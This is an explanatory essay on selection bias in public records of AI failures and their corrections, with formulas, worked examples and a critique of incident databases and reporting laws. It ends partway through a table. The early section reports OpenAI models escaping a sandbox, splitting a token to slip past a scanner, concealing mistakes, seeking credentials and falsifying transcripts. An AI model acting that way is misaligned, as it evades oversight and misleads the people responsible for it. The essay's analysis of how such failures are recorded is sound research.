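# Selection bias in the record of corrected AI failures, and how to estimate what is missing

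## Why a list of fixed failures can overstate how many get fixed

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases available for study differ systematically from the cases an estimate is about. Doctors who judge a disease only by their hospital's patients will overestimate its severity, because people with mild cases stay at home. Companies, journalists and researchers keep records of AI failures, and many of the recorded failures were repaired. But the features that make a failure known often also help to get it repaired, so these records can lead readers to overestimate the share of all AI failures that get repaired.

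### The claim that deployment brings failures to light

AI developers defend releasing their systems early and in stages partly by arguing that use exposes faults while they are still easy to fix. This approach is usually called iterative deployment, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has argued for it for years. About two years after opening its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI makes this a principle, arguing that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

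An example from July 2026 is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes an unreleased model, built to work unattended for very long periods, that had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that pre-deployment tests had not caught. Told to post its results only to Slack, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network) and posted them to the public code site GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it for carrying an authentication token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran.

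OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

That conclusion is modest. OpenAI gives no figure for the share of failures that deployment catches, and the episode shows that monitored use can turn up faults that testing missed. Readers go further when they cite such an episode as evidence about failures in general. One OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, thought it "bodes quite well for safety" that the company had taken a well-loved system down for further testing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the remark on the blog thezvi. He gave OpenAI credit for the pause but also considered how the escapes had come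 to light. The models, he wrote, seemed mostly to be breaking out to report that they had finished a task. A model that broke out for some other reason might leave no such report, and then "we do not find out about those incidents".

Some other misbehaviour had gone unpublished. In September 2026 Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported cases in which OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, searched for leaked credentials or uploaded files to the public internet. Some of these happened in training, and the earliest dated from October 2025, nine months before the July account. OpenAI told the reporters that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such behaviour. It also called the disclosure voluntary, since the industry has no common standard for what to publish. By the end of that month OpenAI was asking for more than lessons from use.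 Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

How much to rely on iterative deployment depends partly on the fraction of failures that get corrected. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepted the strategy for present systems, provided developers also use it to work out when to stop. A developer who overestimates the fraction corrected will tend to stop too late.

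### Failures, incidents and the record

A *failure* here is an occasion when a deployed AI system does something it should not, or a standing fault that makes it do so, whether or not anyone notices. An *incident* is a failure or harm that somebody has noticed, attributed to an AI system and described somewhere. The *record* is the set of publicly known incidents, drawn from databases, news reports, company disclosures and legal filings.

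Each failure has some chance of ending up in the record, called its *inclusion probability*, a term from survey sampling. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI incidents. Its example of a high probability is a chatbot in the United States whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Its example of a low probability is a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, and no journalist writes about it. The chatbot's output is a *conspicuous failure*, one that is vivid, public and easy to attribute to a named system. The credit model's fault is a *diffuse failure*, one whose effects are so small, slow or widely spread that no single case stands out.

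The *apparent correction rate* is the fraction of recorded failures that somebody corrected. The *true correction rate* is the fraction of all failures, recorded or not, that somebody corrected. People who argue from past fixes want the true rate but have at best the apparent rate.

### Two selections

Two filters stand between the whole population of failures and the examples that turn up in an argument.

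One selection effect determines which failures reach the record. Mengesha and colleagues judge that public databases hold only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent acute, dramatic events. Studies that use such reports tend to agree. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slowly accumulating harms such as dependency rarely produce a discrete event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects cases of AI deception from posts on X, so it includes only cases that users recognised, found dramatic enough to post and were free to share. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) makes the general point that accumulated incident reports typically reflect how people report more than how often incidents occur.

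The other filter is people's choice of which recorded failures to cite. Someone arguing that deployment gets problems fixed will pick examples where it did. Every failure in such a set was corrected, so the set's correction rate is 100% whether the true rate is 95% or 5%. Ten such examples show that at least ten failures were corrected, and perhaps how, but they give no information about the true rate. Checking them for accuracy doesn't help, because the examples may all be true and the selection would still be biased.

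Anyone with access to the record can correct for this second filter by counting the recorded failures that nobody fixed, but they can't correct for the first this way because the failures it removes were never recorded. The July account is candid but has the same limit. To check its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had already misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about the kinds of failure OpenAI had found, but the replay could not include kinds that nobody had noticed.

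### The size of the bias

Each failure *i*, numbered from 1 to N, enters the record with probability p, and somebody corrects it with probability c. Both probabilities may vary between failures. We assume for now that the two events are independent for any given failure, so the probability that it is both recorded and corrected is pc.

Write E for an average over all N failures. The record will hold about N × E[p] failures, and about N × E[pc] of those will have a correction. Dividing the second by the first gives the apparent correction rate, E[pc]/E[p]. The covariance of p and c is by definition E[pc] − E[p]E[c], and it is positive when failures with a better chance of reaching the record also tend to have a better chance of correction. Substituting it in gives

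apparent rate = E[pc] / E[p] = E[c] + Cov(p, c) / E[p]

E[c] is the true correction rate, so everything after the plus sign is bias. Survey statisticians have long used a similar expression for the bias caused by people who don't answer questionnaires. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit it to Bethlehem (1988).

If every failure had the same small chance of being recorded, the covariance would be zero and the apparent rate would match the true one, apart from sampling error. Under-recording inflates the rate only when whatever gets a failure recorded also helps get it fixed.

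Survey research supports this. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. It also describes two polls, with response rates of 25% and 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items. Surveys of volunteering are different because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so a survey with a low response rate usually includes too many volunteers. This excess persists within demographic groups, so the standard reweighting by characteristics such as age and sex can't remove it.

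AI failures seem closer to a survey question about volunteering than to a typical poll question, because some of the same things determine whether a failure is fixed and whether it is recorded. Someone must notice a fault and trace it to a system before a developer can repair it or it can be recorded as an incident. Publicity also gives the developer a reason to act. The posting to GitHub was conspicuous because it left a page anyone could see.

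### A worked example with 1,000 failures

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 failures are conspicuous and the other 900 are diffuse. A conspicuous failure has a 50% chance of reaching the record and an 80% chance of being corrected. A diffuse failure has a 1% chance of reaching the record and a 10% chance of being corrected. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for real systems.

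| | Conspicuous | Diffuse | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Inclusion probability (p) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.059 on average |
| Chance of correction (c) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 on average |
| Expected number in the record | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| In the record and corrected | 40 | 0.9 | 40.9 |
| Corrected, recorded or not | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The record holds 59 failures, of which about 41 were corrected, so the apparent correction rate is 69%. The true rate is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%. Conspicuous failures make up a tenth of the population but 85% of the record. The formula gives the same apparent rate. The covariance is 0.0409 − 0.059 × 0.17, or about 0.0309. Dividing that by 0.059 gives a bias of 0.52, and adding the true rate of 0.17 gives 0.69.

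The record is least complete for uncorrected failures. It includes about 18 of the 830 uncorrected failures, or roughly one in 46, compared with about 41 of the 170 corrected ones, or one in four.

If every failure instead had the same 0.059 probability of inclusion, the record would still hold 59 failures and miss 94% of the total. About ten of the 59 would have been corrected, so the apparent correction rate would be 17%, which matches the true rate.

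### What a longer list would do

Collecting more incidents does not necessarily bring the apparent rate closer to the true rate, which is 17% in the example. Suppose better reporting doubles every inclusion probability, to 1 for conspicuous failures and 0.02 for diffuse ones. The record grows to 118 failures with about 82 corrections, and the apparent rate is still 69%. If reporting improves only for conspicuous failures, as seems more likely with more press coverage, the record grows to 109 failures and the apparent rate rises to 74%.

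*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) measures selection bias in surveys from the 2016 American presidential election. About 2.3 million people, some 1% of eligible voters, had answered them. The correlation between answering and voting for Donald Trump was only about −0.005, but that was enough to make the 2.3 million answers no more accurate, as an estimate of Trump's vote share, than a simple random sample of about 400 people who all respond truthfully. In the 1,000-failure example, the correlation between being in the record and being corrected is about 0.35. By the same measure, the 59 recorded failures are a worse guide to the true correction rate than a single failure drawn at random.

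### When the record itself causes the fix

The derivation assumed that recording a failure has no effect on whether anyone fixes it, which is often false. A company may fix a failure because a newspaper wrote about it, or wait to disclose it until the fix is ready.

Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, set out a version that needs no such assumption. Let R be 1 for a failure in the record and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 for a corrected failure and 0 otherwise. Then

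apparent rate − true rate = Cov(R, Y) / recorded share

where the recorded share is the fraction of all failures that are in the record. This is an exact identity about what actually happened, and it holds whatever caused what.

Suppose 1,000 failures are alike in every respect, and each has a 5.9% chance of reaching the record. Developers fix 70% of those that reach it and 10% of the rest. Since p and c are the same for every failure, Cov(p, c) is zero and the first formula gives no bias. But the apparent rate is 70% and the true rate is about 13.5%. Publicity does help get recorded failures fixed in this example, but it would be a mistake to apply the 70% rate to failures that had no publicity.

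The bias can also be downward. If a developer quietly patches most of its faults before anyone outside notices them, those corrected failures never reach the record, and enough of them would make the apparent fix rate too low. The sign of the covariance has to be determined from data, but Flygare and Hedlin point out that the covariance is hard to estimate because some cases are missing from the record.

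In this example, the true correction rate can't be determined from the record alone. The record would contain the same 59 failures and 41 corrections if there were 90 diffuse failures, each with a 10% chance of being recorded, or 9,000, each with a 0.1% chance. The true correction rate would be 47% in the first case and 11% in the second.

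## Deciding what counts as a failure, an opportunity and a correction

The worked example took its count of 1,000 failures as given. With real systems, anyone estimating the share of failures missing from the record must first decide what counts as one failure, an opportunity for it, and a correction of it. These choices can move the recorded share from almost nothing to 100%, even when the facts are the same.

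### One fault and a million bad replies

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot version with a fault that makes it give the wrong dose for a common medicine. It gives a million wrong replies before the developer withdraws it, and 500 people fall ill after taking the wrong dose. A newspaper reports the fault, quotes 20 of the replies and interviews five of those who fell ill.

| Unit | Failures | In the record | Recorded share |
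|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Bad reply | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.002% |
| Person harmed | 500 | 5 | 1% |

All three shares are correct. Someone checking whether faults come to light at all needs the first share, and a health agency probably needs the last. A *failure*, as defined earlier, can be either an occasion or a standing fault, so anyone reporting an estimate has to say which they counted.

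Real cases have the same ambiguity. In 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo released software that made some cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers one faulty series of software releases, 3,067 vehicles and 12 traffic citations. Waymo reported on the form that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. The citations undercount the illegal passes Waymo knew about, because the first one it identified drew no citation. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that other similar incidents had probably already happened.

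Percentages depend on the unit too. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The bug affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message. People who send many requests have many chances to meet a bug. At a constant 0.8%, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a one-in-three chance of at least one bad one. (Anthropic's requests were not independent, since follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.)

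Incident databases do not settle what counts as a failure. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish system flaws, near misses and events that did harm, and they found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues point out that one entry in the AI Incident Database can cover hundreds of harms. By contrast, the OECD's incident monitor groups news articles over a rolling four-day window, so a single event that newspapers return to for months can become several entries.

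The unit also needs a severity threshold. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, examined NHTSA's crash records for highly automated vehicles. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the records because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then set aside 78% of the remainder as milder than the crashes human drivers usually report to police, which left about one in six of the original records.

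### The denominator problem

A count of failures is hard to interpret without the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a failure to occur. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives the standard example. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems.

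Santoro thinks autonomous vehicles are the one field of AI that largely avoids the problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Hiring is much harder to measure. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because neither employers nor vendors have to report the number.

In medicine even the right thing to count is unclear. Santoro offers three candidates:

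- **Every output of a model**, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds, and current records rarely allow anyone to trace a patient's outcome to one of them.
- **Every AI-assisted decision**, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these if their electronic records flagged them, but most don't.
- **Every patient encounter in which an AI system is active.** This is the easiest to approximate, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one.

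In a hypothetical hospital, AI is used in 20,000 patient encounters, assists 40,000 decisions and produces a million outputs, and its errors harm ten patients. The harm rate is one in 2,000 encounters, one in 4,000 decisions or one in 100,000 outputs. A vendor and a patients' group could therefore report different rates, both accurate.

Santoro's view of vehicle crash reporting is somewhat too favorable. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes but not their fleet sizes or mileage, and the agency warns that its counts are not adjusted for exposure. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports. Without them, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate mileage from trade-association totals, Waymo's public milestones and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. They arrived at 57 million miles for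 2024 and 187 million for 2025. Reported incidents rose from 537 to 1,021, but the estimated rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The 2025 rate would be roughly 4 using one share alone and roughly 7 using the other, so it falls either way, but by very different amounts. What counts in the numerator also changed in June 2025, when NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for the less severe crashes and cut down on duplicate reports. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the new rules.

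Even perfectly accurate mileage data would measure exposure poorly for some failures. A car can pass a stopped school bus only if it meets one. If Waymo doubled its driving at night, when few school buses run, its violations per mile would fall without its cars getting any better around buses. The better denominator is the number of encounters with stopped school buses.

### A question in four parts

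Mengesha and colleagues propose a question template that makes these choices explicit: among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [time]? They adapted it from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. The subjects can be people, systems or conversations, and the risk event is the thing to count.

For the school buses, the question might be how many driverless Waymo cars in Austin drive past a school bus before its stop arm retracts each school term, out of all those that meet a bus with its arm out. For hiring, it might be how many job applications an AI tool wrongly rejects each year, out of all those it screens for large US employers. Counting applicants instead of applications is equally valid but gives a different answer, because one person may apply for dozens of jobs.

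The form also helps with searching the record. If a database search returns many entries that fit part of the question but few that fit all of it, the question may be too narrow. The form works less well for deliberate misuse. In voice-cloning fraud, the opportunity could be owning a phone, but the number of phone owners, though easy to count, barely changes from year to year. It could instead be receiving a call from a fraudster, which is closer to the harm, but nobody counts those calls because fraudsters don't report their failed attempts.

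The recorded share is the number of failures in the record divided by the number that occurred, with both counted for the same subjects, opportunity, risk event and period. A correction rate also requires the number of those failures that somebody had corrected, by a stated standard and date.

### Grades of correction

"Fixed" can mean several things. The table separates five grades, with invented results for 100 recorded failures.

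| Grade | What has to be true | Failures that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The developer or operator has publicly accepted that the failure happened | 80 |
| Changed | It has altered the system, or the way people use it, in response | 60 |
| Verified as fixed | Tests or observation in real use show that the failure has stopped | 30 |
| Kept fixed | The failure has stayed away through later versions for a stated period, here a year | 20 |
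| Compensated | The people harmed have received some redress | 5 |

The apparent correction rate could be from 5% to 80%. The grades do not form a strict order, because a developer can change a system without admitting anything and a company can compensate people without repairing the fault. Recording each grade as a separate yes or no is therefore safer.

The Waymo case shows that a system can be "changed" without the fix being "verified". According to the recall report, Waymo validated its fix and installed it on every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November 2025. Austin's school district counted five violations after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. But a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations continued after the December recall, and by late January the district had documented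 23. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had said the fix was complete.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is some evidence of a repair, but it is weaker than it sounds because the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and police act on it.

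Whether the failure was corrected also depends on what is being counted. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker's error was different from the software fault described in the recall. Someone counting faults could therefore mark the recalled fault as fixed and open a new entry, while someone counting illegal passes would say the problem had continued.

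Regulators sometimes recognise a grade between uncorrected and corrected. When Waymo recalled software that could let cars drive into standing water, NHTSA listed an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and new maps, which every affected vehicle had by 20 April 2026. The permanent remedy was still in development.

A test can verify a repair only if it can detect the original failure. Anthropic found that its existing evaluations had missed the loss of quality that users were reporting in 2025, so passing them after the repair would have been little evidence that it had worked. Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations. For one of the bugs, it reversed a change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution without reproducing the problem in that model, which counts as "changed" but hardly as "verified". Anthropic also acknowledged that a separate bug in 2026, which made Claude Code lose track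 of its earlier reasoning, got past human and automated code reviews as well as unit tests.

Corrections can also be temporary. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a word fragment from Claude's output. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but removing it exposed a deeper bug it had hidden. Anyone surveying corrections in spring 2025 would have counted the original problem as solved.

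A failure therefore counts as "kept fixed" only after a waiting period, which recent failures have not completed. Suppose 40 of the 100 failures in the table are too recent for a year's follow-up. The share that stayed fixed should then be 20 of the other 60, or 33%, instead of 20 of 100, or 20%.

Compensation is easier to count by person than by fault. After the 2026 Claude Code problems, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The reset gave some usage back to people whose allowance had drained too fast, but it did not restore lost work, and it also went to subscribers who had noticed no problems.

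Repairing a fault does not correct the failures it has already caused. If the developer in the dosage example withdraws the faulty version and tells nobody, it has corrected one fault but none of the million bad replies. If it also has nine smaller faults that nobody fixes, each of which caused 1,000 bad replies, it has corrected only 10% of its faults, but the one it corrected caused 99% of the bad replies. The 10% measures how reliably the developer finds and repairs faults, and the 99% measures how much of the past failure came from faults that are now gone.

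### Fractions that don't match

Many mistakes come from using different units in the numerator and the denominator. Waymo's 12 citations divided by its 3,067 vehicles, or 0.4%, is not a failure rate, because one car can receive two citations and the number of vehicles doesn't measure how often they met a school bus. Similarly, dividing 59 database entries by an estimated million bad replies greatly understates the recorded share if each entry describes thousands of replies.

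A failure rate also has to come from the same period and conditions as the requests it is applied to. Anthropic's routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests for most of August 2025 and 16% at its peak. Applying the peak rate to the whole month would overstate the number of misrouted requests many times over.

A subtler mistake is to choose a grade of correction that unrecorded failures cannot reach. Public acknowledgement puts a failure in the record, so no unrecorded failure can count as acknowledged. In the earlier example, 59 of 1,000 failures were recorded, so at most 5.9% could have been acknowledged, even if developers had quietly repaired the other 941. Comparing recorded with unrecorded failures requires a grade that both can reach, such as "changed" or "verified as fixed".

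## How a failure gets into the record, or does not

A failure can enter the record through a developer's admission, a newspaper story, a lawsuit or a complaint on social media. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass to become a database entry: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by a database, and fit with that database's scope.

### The six filters

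Detection requires a harm that somebody can notice. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe harms spread over thousands of people that may be impossible to observe in any one person. Harms can also be hard to notice when they develop gradually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a companion chatbot whose replies all comply with its content policy, but which makes the user dependent on it over weeks of conversation.

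Attribution requires someone to recognise an AI system as the cause. A person refused a loan usually can't tell from the bank's letter whether a model or a clerk made the decision. Even in a notorious case, the AI system's role can remain unclear. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families claiming childcare benefits, but Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process.

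Somebody then has to record the failure, and the record has to survive. Companies delete old logs, and an AI agent may tamper with its own. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the agents falsified their transcripts, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

To pass the disclosure filter, a record has to reach someone willing to report it. Companies know most about their own failures but have a strong reason to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, a post on its blog, that a frank written account of a harm is what a claimant's lawyers would want in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 related suits were pending.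 Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as such an account without using the words "harm" or "incident". Developers presumably fix some of these problems, so the private files may hold corrected failures as well as uncorrected ones.

Whether a failure gets into a database depends on how the database finds its material and how it defines an incident. The OECD runs a monitor that classes an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and as a "hazard" if harm was merely plausible. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses as incidents.

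Repair also requires detection and attribution, so these two filters probably help inflate the apparent correction rate. The scope filter can lower it. A fault that a developer repairs before it hurts anyone is at most a hazard under the OECD's definition, so a count of OECD incidents leaves out some of the most successful corrections.

### Small differences, multiplied

The table covers two failures described earlier, the shocking chatbot reply and the biased credit-scoring model. For each filter, it shows an invented chance that the failure passes, given that it has passed the filters above.

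| Filter | Shocking chatbot reply | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 40% |
| Attribution | 95% | 40% |
| Recording | 90% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 30% |
| Capture | 80% | 40% |
| Scope | 95% | 80% |
| **Inclusion probability (product)** | **56%** | **0.8%** |

The chatbot reply is at most three times as likely as the credit score to pass any one filter, but it is about 72 times as likely to reach the record because the pass rates multiply across all six filters. For any failure, halving all six pass rates divides its chance of reaching the record by 64.

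Improving one filter has a limited effect. If databases captured every biased credit score that anyone reported, the inclusion probability would rise only from 0.8% to 1.9%, because the other five filters would still stop 98 of every 100.

Each rate in the table is conditional on passing the earlier filters, which is easy to forget when asking experts to estimate the rates. Suppose half the failures of some kind have a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and the other half have a 10% chance. About 27% of these failures get through all six, nearly all from the first half. After the detection filter, 90% of the remaining failures come from that half, so 82% of the remaining failures pass attribution, and later filters stop an even smaller share. Multiplying the whole population's average rate of 50% across six filters gives only 1.6%, which would make the record look about 17 times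 less complete than it is.

Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates, but sort failures by judgement into three classes. Failures with a high probability of inclusion, such as a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, are sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, and they hurt vocal, English-speaking people with resources. Failures in the moderate class can be detected and recorded but are harder to attribute or disclose. They include bias claims pursued in court, problems found in academic surveys, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for security reasons.

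Failures with a low inclusion probability are slow and diffuse, affect marginalised or remote people, and occur where records are poor or operators have reasons to stay silent. In the biased credit model scenario, for example, the operator eventually replaces the model without anyone ever naming the pattern, so the fault disappears without being corrected.

### Three databases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles, along with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors then pick out the distinct incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues described the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to follow the foreign press.

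Despite the figure of 123, a few people do much of the work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that, as of May 2024, four named individuals had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents. If one of them changed jobs or interests, the effect on submissions could look like a trend in AI failures. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in the database's intake in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents.

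The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic and much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by the same 2026 count. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They then classify the individual articles, and each event receives the most common label among its articles. The software then compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and uses a language model to determine whether to merge them.

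Merging should prevent some of the double counting that the four-day window causes, but the OECD acknowledges that later articles are still likely to become a separate event. The monitor also picks up general stories about a pattern of harm rather than a single incident.

A database with more entries can describe fewer cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries, but after removing duplicates and general stories, they were left with three individual cases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, six of which were individual cases. The two searches used slightly different filters, so the comparison is rough.

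Double counting can distort the correction rate as well as the total. Newspapers return to a failure when a regulator acts or a company announces a repair, so corrected failures may generate more entries. Suppose a monitor covers ten failures, and the developer fixed two of them. If the fixed failures have four entries each and the other eight have one each, counting entries gives a correction rate of 8 out of 16, or 50%, while counting failures gives 2 out of 10, or 20%. Merging entries about the same failure before calculating the rate removes this distortion.

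AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It held 905 incidents in May 2024. It defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, which would exclude most slow harms, but it also lists controversies. In one of these, scientific journals published papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene judge not to be an incident by the OECD's definition. Anyone using the list to count failures may need to remove such entries first.

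A failure can also be in a database but hard to find. In August 2024 the AI Incident Database had no filter for incidents affecting workers. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched it for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search returned 126 of the 721 incidents, and Ledford classed only 57 of those as labour-related after reading them. The search would have missed any labour-related incidents described in other words. The OECD's monitor did have a category for workers, but 35% of the US entries in that category concerned future threats.

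### Measured and asserted skew

The databases are lopsided by news source, company and country. Agarwal and Nene found that, as of May 2024, the eight outlets supplying the most reports to the AI Incident Database were all British or American and published mainly in English, with the Guardian first. Six companies (Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise) had deployed the systems involved in 24% of the database's incidents. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents were in the United States and 2% in India.

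These counts describe what is in the databases, but they don't by themselves show bias. AIAAIC's 47% share for the United States would be accurate if 47% of all AI failures happened there. Tesla has many cars on the road and Google has many users, so both would feature heavily even in a complete list. Showing that a group is over-represented requires an independent figure for its share of failures, or at least of exposure.

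Comparing databases with each other avoids part of this problem because they all record events from the same world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* collected 1,331 child-related incidents that met one set of criteria, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor supplied about 24 times as many as the AI Incident Database, although it is only six to ten times as large, depending on whether one counts hazards. A child-related incident's chance of inclusion therefore seems to depend heavily on the database. However, the study removed duplicates, and if it credited shared incidents to the OECD, 47 understates how many of these incidents the AI Incident Database held.

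Attention also shifts between topics over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a study of the OECD's own data, sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and some are covered intermittently. Chen and colleagues saw a similar shift in the AI Incident Database, where reports about robots declined after 2018 while reports about self-driving cars kept growing.

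A fall in a problem's share of reports is weak evidence that the problem has become less common. If reports of it go from 50 out of 500 to 60 out of 1,000, its share drops from 10% to 6% even though the number of reports has risen. We also can't tell from shares whether the world has changed or editors' interests have. The jump in reports about generative AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably reflects both changes.

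The claim that the record favours sudden events over slow ones, the skew that matters most for correction rates, is largely asserted rather than measured. Mengesha and colleagues make the claim, citing earlier work, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* says that public reporting systematically diverges from what happens to children. Neither compares the record with an independent count of slow harms. Ledford's warning that relying on news "risks overrepresenting some sectors" is reasonable but likewise not a measurement.

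In the study of children, sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,219 incidents for which the researchers could identify a harm to an individual child, while the codes for anxiety and desensitisation have no incidents at all. AI has probably made some children anxious, which suggests that the record is missing cases. But each incident received only one code for individual harm, so anxiety was not counted when something worse also happened, and some cases may have been coded as emotional distress instead.

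Addiction or compulsive use is a partial counterexample in the same data. It is among the slowest harms, yet it accounts for 79 incidents and is the largest type of psychological harm in the study. Lawsuits may be part of the reason, because filing one turns years of gradual harm into an event with a date and a named defendant. If so, slow harms enter the record mostly where victims can sue.

The assertion is still plausible, since slow harms face obvious obstacles at the detection and attribution filters. It supports a guess about the direction of an adjustment, but estimating its size requires other evidence.

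### What the law adds

A legal duty to report mainly affects the disclosure filter. Three laws, in Europe, California and New York, impose such duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. LawAI analyses the European and Californian laws, and *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) covers New York's. The Californian deadlines below come from a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

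| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
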